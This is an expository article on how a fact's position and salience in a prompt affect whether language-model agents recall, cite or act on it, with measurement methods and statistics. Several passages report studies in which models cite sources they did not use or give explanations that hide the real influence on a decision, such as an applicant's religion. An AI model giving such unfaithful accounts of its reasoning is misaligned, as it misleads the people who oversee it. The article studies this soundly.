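# How the position and prominence of information in a prompt affect whether language-model agents use it

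## What it means for an agent to use a stated fact

A large language model is a program that reads text and continues it piece by piece. A language-model agent is such a model run in a loop, in which it reads a text, chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again. Companies use agents to write software, search the web and handle purchases, and social scientists use them as stand-ins for people in simulated experiments. In both uses, the agent can draw only on its training and the text it reads, which is called the prompt or context. Anyone who wants the agent to take account of something specific to the task, such as a spending limit or a supplier's bankruptcy, has to get it into the prompt.

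Putting a fact in the prompt does not guarantee that an agent will use it, and "use" can mean several things. An agent can repeat a fact when asked and then act as if it had never read it. It can cite a fact as its reason when the fact made no difference, or be influenced by a fact it never mentions. The fact's position and prominence in the prompt affect all of these, though not equally.

### What a prompt contains and how it becomes an action

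Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the prompt is assembled for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The prompt opens with a system message, a list of tools the model may call, and general instructions. It then gives the agent's permissions, the user's standing preferences and the current working folder, and ends with the user's request. Each item's role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) indicates how much weight the model should give it. Many agents also receive retrieved documents, which are passages a search system has selected as likely to help.

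Software converts all this text into tokens, which are numbered words or word fragments, and the model generates new tokens. If these form a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder, the surrounding program runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model writes a message to the user instead.

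An action is text that a program can carry out, and it can be as short as one letter. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) prints a complete prompt for a repeated game between two players. It starts with the rules, including four lines of payoffs, continues with the history of eight rounds, and ends with a request for a single letter, A or B. In this example, B earns more than A whatever the other player does (9.6 or 7.9 points, against 4.2 or 4.4). The payoff lines therefore contain everything the model needs to choose well, but they appear well above the history, and the model has to use them when it writes its one letter at the end.

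In Codex's loop, each new prompt begins with the entire previous one. A warning in the instructions therefore stays the same distance from the start of the prompt, but each command and its output move it further from the end, where the model chooses its next action. When a setting changes partway through, Codex adds a new message without removing the old one, so the same prompt can contain both an outdated fact and its replacement.

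When the prompt nears the maximum length that the model can handle, the agent performs compaction, which means replacing the history with a shorter version. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance becomes clear only later. The same guide describes agents that keep a list of file names and open the files as needed. If such an agent never opens a file, the facts in that file are not in its prompt. Some apparent failures to use a fact therefore occur because the fact had been removed from the prompt, or had never been in it, when the agent made its choice.

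### Position, salience and relevance

Suppose an agent books hotels, and one line of its prompt reads "The Hotel Miramar has no lift." The fact's position is where that line appears, such as in the opening instructions or directly above the request to book. Its salience is how prominent the line is. The same words could appear in the middle of a long description of the hotel or in capitals under their own heading. Its relevance is how much it should affect the decision, which is a great deal if the traveller uses a wheelchair and very little if the traveller has asked for a ground-floor room. Moving or reformatting the line doesn't change its relevance, so it looks suspicious if doing so changes the booking.

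Psychologists have long studied such effects in people. *CogBias* (2026), a study of cognitive biases in language models, treats them as a separate family of biases, in which the form of information affects judgement independently of its content.

Isolating one of the three properties takes care. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested a model that graded other agents' work after reading a supposed expert's verdict. The experimenters kept the verdict's wording fixed and placed it in the system prompt, in the user's message or partway through the history. The verdict swayed the grading model in every position, most strongly in the system prompt. But a system prompt also carries more authority than a remark in the history, so authority changed along with position.

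*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) separates relevant from irrelevant influences more cleanly, using scenarios in which two reports disagree. It varies the relevant factor, when the reported events took place, independently of the irrelevant order in which the reports appear in the text. Event time shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 52.3 percentage points, and text order shifted them almost as much, by 43.7 points. For GPT-6 Sol, the shifts were 99.8 and 0.2 points.

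### Present, recalled, cited, acted on

A fact is present if it is anywhere in the prompt when the agent chooses an action. The agent recalls the fact if it can answer a direct question about it, and cites the fact if its reasoning or explanation refers to it. The fact changes the action if the agent would have acted differently if the fact had been different. A fact must be present for any of the other three to occur, unless the model already learned it in training. Recall, citation and a changed action can each occur without the other two.

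The easiest case to document is one where the model recalls a fact but the fact has no effect on its action. In another part of their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues gave one of two conflicting sources a good record (seven of eight earlier reports correct) and the other a poor one (four of eight), then swapped the records. When asked which source had the better record, Qwen3.8-27B was right 99.5% of the time, but swapping the records shifted its choice between the two reports by 0.0 points. GPT-6 Sol identified the better source every time and reversed its choice every time the records were swapped. The benchmark doesn't define a correct choice, but since everything else was matched, it is hard to think of a good reason to ignore the records.

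*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three examples from a small text maze in which the model correctly reports that a direction is blocked but moves that way anyway. These examples show that this happens, but not how often.

Agents working on longer tasks leave far more useful information unused. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) added a command to a simulated set of phone apps and documented that it returned the complete solution to the task. The model gpt-oss-120b had that documentation in its prompt in 97.54% of runs but called the command in only 0.53%. Nobody asked the model a recall question, so these figures alone don't show whether it overlooked the command or chose not to use it.

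A model can also cite a passage it did not use to reach its answer. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave a small model five retrieved passages and had it mark each sentence of its answer with the passage it came from. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The researchers then pasted four words of that answer onto the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary. About one in seven citations followed the pasted words on questions drawn from Wikipedia, and about one in thirty did on a set drawn from the wider web. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, had called this behaviour post-rationalization, meaning that the model settles on an answer and then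 attaches a source that looks right.

A model can even cite a fact that it has misread. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked open models to choose among several short profiles and explain why they had ruled one out. About 32% of the specific explanations criticized a profile for lacking information that it contained.

A fact can influence an agent's choice without appearing in its explanation, and this is the case that most worries people who oversee agents. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 decide on loan applications that were identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, the model rejected the first applicant, citing a high debt-to-income ratio, then approved the second, citing good credit that outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation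 mentioned religion. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions more often, by a small margin of 3.7 percentage points. Where the decision differed between versions, only 12.4% of responses cited religion as a factor, so a reader of the explanations would have missed most of the effect.

How often an agent is found to cite a fact depends partly on how the researcher defines citation. Arcuschin and colleagues count a fact from the application as cited only if the model treats it as a consideration, not if the model merely repeats it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, use a stricter standard. They planted a user's preference in the prompt and checked whether the model's written reasoning said it would tailor its answer to that preference. All 15 models made such statements less often when the preference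 appeared in a tool result than when the same words appeared in the user's message.

There is less evidence that a fact can affect an agent's action when the agent cannot recall it. Sobotka and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read hidden facts about a game, such as an opponent's card, from a model's internal activity. In four of five tests, the classifiers did better than the model did when asked directly. The model had to infer these facts because the prompt did not state them, so the result is only indirect evidence about stated facts. Still, it is reason enough not to conclude from a wrong answer that the information had no influence.

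### Why designers and researchers need to tell these apart

Designers put facts and rules in prompts so that the agent will act on them, and many have relied on rules of thumb about where to put them. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that earlier Claude models sometimes needed to read an instruction twice, or were more likely to follow instructions at the end of the context than at the start. Engineers therefore described some tools in two places. For newer models, Anthropic deleted over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Advice about placement can thus become outdated when the model changes. However, an overall coding score might not reveal a change in how the agent treats one particular warning.

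Researchers who use agents to simulate people face a different problem, because a response that does not change with a stated fact is ambiguous. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, gave GPT-4 a political identity, described a shop that raised the price of snow shovels after a storm, and asked how fair this was. Larger increases drew harsher ratings, and socialist agents were harsher than libertarian ones, so the model evidently used both the price and the political identity. If the ratings had been the same at every price, it would have been unclear whether people with that identity do not mind the increase or the model never took it into account.

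Experimenters who work with human subjects often use a manipulation check, a question that tests whether participants noticed the treatment. Passing the check is weaker evidence that the subject used the information when the subject is an agent. In coordination games in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), new information about the other player changed what the models believed about that player's identity but had little effect on how well they coordinated. According to *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), a simulation can also match a human result for the wrong reason. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) documents that changing the treatment can also change what sort of person the model is simulating, so a difference in behaviour may not come from the stated fact.

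### A fishery with a one-line notice

A simulated fishery illustrates the distinctions. The original is part of GovSim, an environment that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024 to test, according to *Kant-Q* (2026), whether language-model agents can sustain a shared resource. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) prints the prompt for one version, in which each agent is a fisherman on a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agent chooses how much to catch, from 0 to 100 tons, and earns $1,000 per ton. Its goal is to maximize its income over many months. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) describes a variant in which the agents can also send each other public messages.

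How much the agents catch should depend on how many fish are in the lake. In the version of the fishing game in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents share a lake, and the fish they leave double before the next round, up to the lake's capacity. If the lake holds 100 tons, each agent can take 10 tons every round indefinitely, because the remaining 50 tons double to 100. The same requests would empty a lake that held only 40 tons.

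Suppose an experimenter adds one line to an agent's prompt that says either that the fish stock is scarce or that it is plentiful. Nothing else in the prompt indicates the size of the stock. The line appears either early, just after the description of the lake, or at the end of the prompt. This makes four prompts, which differ in one word and in the position of one line.

| Outcome | What it would look like in the fishery |
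|---|---|
| Present | The notice is in the prompt when the agent names its catch |
| Recalled | Asked separately, the agent correctly answers "scarce" or "plentiful" |
| Cited | The agent's reasoning refers to the state of the stock |
| Acted on | The agent names a different catch when "scarce" replaces "plentiful" |

If a fishing agent reads a notice that stocks are "scarce", catches 5 tons and explains that stocks are low, it appears to have used the notice. But if it also catches 5 tons when the notice says "plentiful", the notice didn't affect its catch, and the agent was cautious anyway. Another agent might use the notice without mentioning the stock, catching 4 tons when it reads "scarce" and 12 when it reads "plentiful". Moving the notice to the last line of the prompt could make an agent mention the stock more often, make its catch depend more on the stock, or both.

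## How the use of a fact is measured

The fishery table lists four outcomes, and each needs a different kind of evidence. Presence is the easiest to check, because a researcher can search the text the model received. She tests recall by asking the agent about the fact, and checks citation by reading what the agent wrote. To learn whether the fact changed the agent's action, she has to change the prompt and run the agent again, and some ways of doing this are much better than others.

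### Recall probes

A recall probe is a direct question about something in the prompt, such as "Does the notice describe the fish stock as scarce or plentiful?" It is easy to run and has a right answer. A pass shows only that the model can find the fact when asked about it. Guessing also inflates the score, because a model that never read the notice can pick between two possible answers and be right about half the time.

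The result depends a good deal on what the researcher asks. In the benchmark with two conflicting sources, Zhang and colleagues asked about the same track records in several ways. Qwen3.8-27B almost always named the source with the better record. When asked for the exact number of correct reports, it got both sources' numbers right only 36.2% of the time. When both sources had been right seven times out of eight, it chose the option "equal" in only 0.3% of cases. Whether this model "recalls" the records therefore depends partly on how recall is defined. It makes sense to ask only for what the decision requires, which here is which source did better.

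### Citation rates

The citation rate is the share of runs in which the agent's reasoning or explanation refers to the fact. The easiest way to count these references is string matching, in which a program searches the text for words such as "scarce" or "stock". Human coders can read for meaning, but they are slow. Many researchers therefore use a second language model as a judge and have people check a sample of its classifications.

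These methods can give quite different results. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three of them to the same 10,276 pieces of reasoning. Each came from a case in which one of twelve open models, answering an exam question, had switched to the answer suggested by a misleading hint in the prompt. A search for 38 text patterns found an acknowledgement of the hint in 74.4% of these cases. The figure rose to 82.6% when a panel of three judge models reviewed the remaining cases. It was 69.7% when a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

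The gap was far wider for hints that took the form of someone's opinion, such as a professor's suggestion. For these hints, the search patterns and panel together found acknowledgements in 97.3% of cases, while the single judge found them in 53.9%. In nearly all the cases where the two methods disagreed, the text mentioned the opinion but the single judge classed it as not relying on that opinion. The ranking of the twelve models also depended on the method, with Qwen3.5-27B first under one and seventh under the other.

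The same disagreement can arise in the fishery. If an agent writes "The notice says fish are scarce, but my goal is income" and then catches 30 tons, a string match counts this as a citation, but a strict judge might not. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) notes that a model may restate a hint to reject it. The paper instructed its judge to look for statements that the hint had influenced the answer. The judge agreed with human coders on 80% of 100 cases, which is respectable but still allows considerable error in a reported rate.

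It is therefore risky to compare citation rates across studies. Comparing an early notice with a late one within a single study is safer, as long as the same method scores both. Even then, a string match could mislead if the late notice only led the agent to copy its wording more exactly. However carefully citations are scored, they also don't prove influence, because, as Gema and colleagues point out, reporting a decision to use a cue is separate from depending on it.

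### Removing the fact

The most obvious experiment is to delete the fact and see what changes. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) treats this as a question about a counterfactual, namely how the model would have behaved without that piece of context. The usual score, which *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) writes out, compares the probability of the model's actual answer with and without the fact:

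removal score = log Pr(answer | full prompt) − log Pr(answer | prompt without the fact)

If deleting the fishery notice lowers the probability of "5 tons" from 0.6 to 0.3, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. A score of zero means the answer is just as likely without the notice.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, adapted the idea to agents, whose prompts contain long histories. They replay a finished run piece by piece and note where the probability of the agent's final action jumps. They then give every sentence in that piece two scores. The "probability drop" is the removal score, and a high value suggests that the sentence was necessary. The "probability hold" compares the action's probability given that sentence alone with its probability given the whole history up to that point, which suggests whether the sentence was sufficient. In one of their eight constructed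 cases, a budgeting assistant meant to favour extreme frugality recommended a $1,000 chair. The method traced this to an earlier message in which the user said that an expensive laptop had saved money and brought in extra income.

Deleting a fact to measure its use can fail when the prompt states the fact twice, because removing one copy may change nothing while the other remains. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) prove that two exact duplicates both get zero on their score, which measures what each part of the prompt adds to the rest. They consider this a strength, since repeating a sentence shouldn't make it look more important. But if an engineer puts a spending limit in both the system prompt and a tool description, neither copy would appear to matter under this score, even if the agent obeys the limit every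 time. To measure the limit's effect, the engineer would need to delete both copies together.

A low removal score can also mean that the model had already learned the fact in training. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that edited prompts may read unnaturally, so the model may react to the odd wording rather than to the missing information.

In the fishery, deleting a notice can also mislead the researcher, because an agent with no notice still has to assume something about the stock. If it assumes that fish are plentiful, deleting a "plentiful" notice will change nothing, and the researcher may conclude that the agent ignores such notices, even though it might cut its catch sharply on reading "scarce".

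Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Guessing Without Momentum*, ran the reverse experiment, in which they added a fact. Their agent, which used a Qwen model, played ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. It often made several moves at once and then saw pictures of only some of the resulting boards, so it could miss a colour that appeared briefly in between. The researchers restored failed plays to a chosen moment and let the agent continue from there ten times with a sentence about the missed colour and ten times without it. Across three of these moments, each from a different game, the agent mentioned the colour in 29 of 30 continuations with the sentence and 9 of 30 without it. It completed the level in 14 of 30 continuations in both conditions.

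Much as in the fishery example, what the agent talked about changed a lot, while its performance did not visibly change. But with only 30 runs on each side, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in completions extends about 25 percentage points in both directions, so the comparison could have missed the effect of a fairly useful sentence. Also, in a fourth game, where the researchers had first noticed the problem, completions rose from 9 of 20 to 17 of 20 at one point.

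The runs without the sentence were essential. In the second round of the experiment, all four restored plays had originally failed, yet 19 of 40 continuations completed the level without help. Anyone who added the sentence and succeeded on a single try would have credited it with a success that happens about half the time without it.

### Gradient-based saliency scores

Some earlier work tried to find the influential parts of a prompt without editing it. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, and calculus gives the rate at which the probability of an action would change if those numbers moved very slightly. This rate is the gradient. A common refinement, integrated gradients, averages it along a straight path from a neutral baseline input to the real one:

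saliency of a number = (its real value − its baseline value) × average gradient along the path

Adding up the results for all of a token's numbers gives the token's score.

Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, used these scores on agents in two text games, one about moving around a grid and the other about household chores. Each prompt contained the possible actions, the goal, a description of the scene and the agent's inventory. They presented this information in four formats and compared the saliency of its parts in a model with 78 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Before any training on the household game, the inventory scored highest in one format and the list of possible actions scored highest in two others. They attribute the shared result in those two formats to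 the parts being in the same order.

Training on one format shifted the scores towards the goal in that format but didn't make them consistent across formats. In some cases, success also fell by around 30% when a model trained on one format was tested on another. The study was therefore early in detecting a real sensitivity to presentation.

Saliency can't show how the agent would have acted with a different inventory, because a minute change to a token's numbers doesn't turn "scarce" into "plentiful" and usually doesn't correspond to any word. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so it can't be used on most commercial models.

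It is difficult to check whether attribution scores are accurate. One test hides tokens according to their scores and checks whether the output changes. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that a method that assigns higher scores overall will keep more of the text and may pass for that reason alone. It corrects for this and proposes a gradient method suited to current language models. To find out what affects a model's decision, however, it is usually simpler to change the words in the prompt and see whether the decision changes.

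### Swapping the value

The swap effect is the most direct measure of whether a fact changes an action. The researcher prepares two prompts that are identical except for the fact's value, one favouring action A and the other favouring action B, and compares how often the agent chooses B:

swap effect = Pr(B | evidence favours B) − Pr(B | evidence favours A)

The swap effect is 100 percentage points if the agent always follows the evidence, zero if the value makes no difference to how often it chooses B, and negative if it tends to do the opposite of what the evidence favours. In the fishery, if B is restraint, the swap effect is the rate of restraint under "scarce" minus the rate under "plentiful".

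Swapping avoids several problems with deletion. Both prompts read naturally and have nearly the same length, everything after the notice stays where it was, and the agent never has to fill a gap with an assumption. The method also works on any model that accepts text, including closed ones.

An agent can react to the fact even if the swap effect is zero. Opposite reactions in different scenarios can cancel out in the average. Any notice about fish stocks might also make an agent careful, and a swap can't detect that because both prompts contain a notice.

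### A benchmark built on swaps

Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark around this measure. They wrote 500 fictional scenarios and sent each of 13 models 48 separate requests per scenario, 312,000 in all. In a typical scenario, two observers disagree about whether a binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. In one version, the observer who says "upper" has the better track record, seven out of eight against four. In the other version, that observer has the worse record. The model must say which location the evidence supports better.

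The main results come from the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios:

| Model | Identified the better source | Swap effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 3.7 to 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 27.7 to 38.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 100.0 to 100.0 |

Recall is almost perfect in every row, so it doesn't predict the differences in the next column. Occasional recall failures don't explain the low swap effects either. When the researchers kept only the scenarios in which a model had identified the better source in both versions, Qwen3.8-27B's effect was still 0.0 and GPT-5.4's was still 6.3.

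The choice has no single correct answer, so the swap column is not a ranking from worst to best. The question is where the binder is at 14:00, but the only trusted record covers 10:00, and the observers' evidence covers 12:00 and has incomplete identifying details. A better track record makes one observer more believable, but it doesn't establish where the binder is.

A model could also stick with the trusted 10:00 record whatever the observers say. That would be inflexible but not a misreading, and the model's swap effect would be zero. The benchmark therefore counts changes in the choice rather than correct choices. When the researchers added a trusted record for 14:00, the question did have a right answer, and Qwen3.8-27B gave it every time.

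The two extreme scores also exaggerate the difference in how much the records influenced the models. When a model must choose between two options, a slight preference can completely reverse its answers. GPT-6 Sol's 100 points therefore show that the records changed every decision, but their influence on each one may have been small. Qwen3.8-27B was set to always output the most probable token, so the records could have lowered its probability of answering "upper" from 90% to 60% without changing any of its answers.

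Zhang and colleagues ran the Qwen models with step-by-step reasoning switched off and the commercial models with their providers' default settings, which may explain part of the gap between Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol. The swap effect also varied with the material. GPT-5.4's was 16.2 points in a set of 80 scenarios written in more natural prose, compared with 6.3 points in the controlled set. A swap effect therefore describes a model under particular settings and in a particular kind of scenario.

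### Matched pairs, separate contexts and sham controls

The benchmark also uses matched pairs, the most basic precaution for making such numbers trustworthy. Some scenarios make "upper cabinet" sound more plausible than others do, whoever has the better record. If the two versions used different sets of scenarios, this variation would mix with the effect of the records. Comparing the two versions of each scenario removes this variation and usually reduces the random error too.

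The recall probe and the decision also need separate contexts. If a researcher asks an agent whether fish are scarce and then asks how much it will catch in the same conversation, the probe draws attention to the fact and places it near the end of the prompt, along with the agent's own answer. The benchmark sent each question as a new request containing the full scenario but none of the model's earlier answers.

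Some models also favour whichever option comes first, which can mask the effect of the evidence. Zhang and colleagues listed the options in one order in 250 scenarios and in the other order in the remaining 250. Randomizing the order does much the same. Shuffling the order of the runs also helps, because a provider might update its model between Monday's "scarce" runs and Tuesday's "plentiful" ones.

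The last precaution is a sham control, used when an experiment adds text such as a reminder that repeats the notice. The reminder lengthens the prompt and pushes other material further from the end, and either change could affect the agent regardless of the reminder's content. The sham is text of the same length and form with no relevant information, so the effect of the reminder's content is the difference between the results with the reminder and with the sham. This control matters because a sham alone cut Qwen3.5-27B's sensitivity to the order of the text from 41.8 points to 16.0.

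### The fishery in numbers

The following invented figures show how the measures relate to each other and how many runs a researcher needs. Suppose "restraint" means catching 10 tons or less, and the researcher runs each of the four fishery prompts 100 times.

| Invented results | Early notice | Notice in last line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that cite the stock | 20% | 80% | 60 points |
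| Restraint when "scarce" | 45% | 48% | |
| Restraint when "plentiful" | 40% | 41% | |
| Swap effect | 5 points | 7 points | 2 points |

Moving the notice to the last line raises the citation rate by 60 points and the swap effect by 2 points. These differences are also position gaps. A position gap is the difference between the best and worst scores when the same fact is placed at different positions in the prompt.

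The two differences are not equally certain. The citation rate for each placement rests on 200 runs, because both values of the notice count towards it, and the standard error of the 60-point difference is only 4 points. The difference in swap effects combines four separate percentages, each with its own random error. For a percentage p from n runs, the variance is p(1 − p)/n, and the variances of the four cells add up:

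standard error = √[(0.45 × 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.48 × 0.52 + 0.41 × 0.59) / 100] = √0.0098 ≈ 0.099

The standard error of the difference between the two swap effects is about 10 percentage points, five times the difference itself, and the 95% interval runs from roughly −17 to +21 points. The experiment shows that placement has a large effect on citation, but this interval is too wide to show that placement leaves decisions unchanged. The experiment also does not establish that the notice affects decisions at all, since the swap effects of 5 and 7 points each have a standard error of about 7.

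A position gap is the best score minus the worst, so it can never be negative, and random error alone will produce a gap. Even if the swap effect were the same at every position, an experiment of this size would show a gap of about 8 points on average. Testing more positions increases the gap expected from random error.

How many runs would be enough? Suppose the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point difference between the two swap effects, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. These two requirements correspond to 0.84 and 1.96 standard errors. The four p(1 − p) terms sum to almost 1, so the number of runs per cell is:

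n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1 / 0.10² ≈ 780

This comes to about 3,100 runs for all four cells. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs, and detecting a true difference of 2 points would take about 19,500 runs per cell.

Many experiments are far smaller. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), which examines when one model defers to another, used 50 trials per condition. It calculated that this was enough to detect medium-to-large effects, such as a rise from 50% to about 74%, and so treats its null results with caution. Fifty trials is reasonable for testing whether a fact has a large effect, but far too few for testing whether moving the fact changes that effect by a few percentage points.

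An agent's results can vary between runs even at temperature 0, a setting at which a model should always pick its most probable next token. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, including runs at temperature 0. At that setting, one agent solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks across ten identically configured passes through the benchmark. Small numerical differences in how the hardware processes requests can change one token, and in a long task the agent then reads its own changed output and may take a different route. The runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text.

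The researcher could gain precision without adding thousands of runs. In the fishery, she could compare the average catch in tons, which uses more of the data than a yes-or-no measure of restraint. She could also write many different lake scenarios and run each one with all four versions of the prompt. Comparing the versions within each lake would remove the variation between lakes, and the result would not depend on the wording of a single prompt.

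## How moving a fact through the prompt changes the answer

Most of what researchers know about position comes from experiments in which a model answers questions about documents. These experiments test whether the model can find and repeat a fact more than how it makes a decision. Their most famous result, from 2023, doesn't describe today's leading models well. Position can still matter a good deal when a prompt is very long or when the model has to weigh conflicting evidence.

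### The standard test and the U-shaped curve

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for this work in *Lost in the Middle*. They collected 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a Wikipedia paragraph that answers it. For each question, a search system found 19 more passages that looked relevant but didn't contain the answer. The model read all 20 passages, about 3,000 tokens, and then the question. The researchers tested it with the answering passage in first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth and last position. A response counted as correct if it contained an accepted answer. A plot of accuracy against the passage's position would be flat if the model used every part of its prompt equally well.

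OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo had a U-shaped accuracy curve. It answered 75.8% of the questions correctly when the passage containing the answer came first, 53.8% when it came tenth and 63.2% when it came last. With no passages at all, using only what it had learned in training, it answered 56.1% correctly, slightly more than when the answer was in the middle of the prompt.

Psychologists have long known of a similar pattern in people, who tend to remember the first items on a list (primacy) and the last items (recency) best. *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023) tested the Pythia family of models for both effects, using lists of 20 facts. All of the models showed primacy but only some showed recency, and the recency effect differed between two versions of the same models.

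The phrase "lost in the middle" suggests a failing that all models share to a similar degree. The 2023 figures are much more uneven than that:

| Accuracy with the answer in place | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | Position gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% | 22.0 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 16.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% | 4.5 |
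| Claude-1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 4.2 |

The drop of more than 20 points was for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Claude-1.3 lost only about 4 points when the answering passage was in the middle. But it scored 76.1% when it read that passage alone, and adding the other 19 lowered its score by at least 16 points wherever the answering passage was placed. Its flatter curve therefore doesn't mean it used the passages well.

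Search results normally come with the best first, so a model might reasonably trust the top of the list, which would explain part of the curve. Liu and colleagues tested this by shuffling the passages that didn't contain the answer and telling the model that the order was random. Accuracy fell slightly when the answer came first and rose slightly when it came in the middle or at the end, but the curve was still U-shaped.

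### Smaller gaps in newer models

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on eight newer models, ranging from Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. The researchers again used 20 documents and five positions, with 500 questions in each of four languages. They summarized each curve by its position gap, the highest accuracy at any position minus the lowest.

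| Position gap (points) | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

The English gap was 6.8 points for the smallest model and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Across all eight models, the average gap was smallest in English, at 3.1 points, compared with 4.0 in Chinese and 4.6 in both Arabic and Spanish. GPT-5.2 was an exception, with its smallest gap in Arabic.

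Chance could account for much of a gap as small as GPT-5.2's, which in English is 2.1 points, or about ten questions out of 500. If moving the document changed the result on 8% of the questions at random, without favoring any position, the best and worst of five positions would still differ by about 2 points on average. However, Li and colleagues found that most models still did better with the answer at the beginning or end than in the middle, and chance alone would be unlikely to produce that pattern so often. The U-shaped curve seems to remain, in a much shallower form.

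Some of the drop from 22.0 to 2.1 must come from an easier test rather than better models. Li and colleagues drew their 19 other documents at random from the same dataset, while a search system had picked the 2023 passages for their resemblance to the question. When Liu and colleagues tried random passages in a side experiment, every model's accuracy rose, although the models still had trouble using the whole prompt. Nobody has measured how much of the drop is due to the easier test.

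An easy test can also hide a position effect. In *Serial Position Effects of Large Language Models*, Guo and Vosoughi (2025) found such effects in many models and tasks, and the effects tended to be smaller where accuracy was higher. They point out that this is partly arithmetic, since a model that gets everything right cannot do better in one position than in another.

Li and colleagues also tested two DeepSeek models in thinking mode, in which a model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Both models' results varied less across positions in this mode than in ordinary mode. To find out why, they examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better in thinking mode. In 38.4% of them, the ordinary mode had failed to compare or reconcile conflicting documents. In another 27.7%, it had cited some documents but missed the most relevant one. The remaining cases had no clear explanation.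 Li and colleagues call thinking models almost immune to position bias, which fits their results, but two models from one company are limited evidence about thinking models in general.

All these figures come from tests that use 20 short documents and a factual question, with the whole answer in one document. The question also specifies what to look for. An agent in the middle of a task often has no such help. When choosing a supplier, for example, it may need to take account of a bankruptcy mentioned earlier in the prompt, without being asked which supplier is bankrupt. A small gap on the standard test is therefore good evidence that the model can find a fact anywhere in a prompt of this size, but much weaker evidence that it will use the fact unasked.

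### The order of answer options

Position works differently when the model has to choose from a short list, but studies of early chat models found large effects there too. *Primacy Effect of ChatGPT* (2023) asked ChatGPT to choose one of 42 labels for a piece of text and shuffled the labels before every request. The model still tended to choose labels near the top. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023) looked for the orderings that helped and hurt most. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 58% on abstract algebra questions in the original order, but reordering the options could lower its score to 31% or raise it to 82%.

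Li and colleagues measured the same thing in newer models with about 14,000 four-option exam questions. They put the right answer at (A) for every question, then at (B), (C) and (D), and compared the scores. Scores were generally highest when the answer came first, and they did not recover at the last position as they had in the document test. Distance is unlikely to be the reason, because the options are short and right next to the question. More likely, a model that is uncertain of the answer leans towards the first option, which raises its score when that option is correct. Because the first option was always labelled A, the test can't distinguish a preference for the first position from a preference for the letter.

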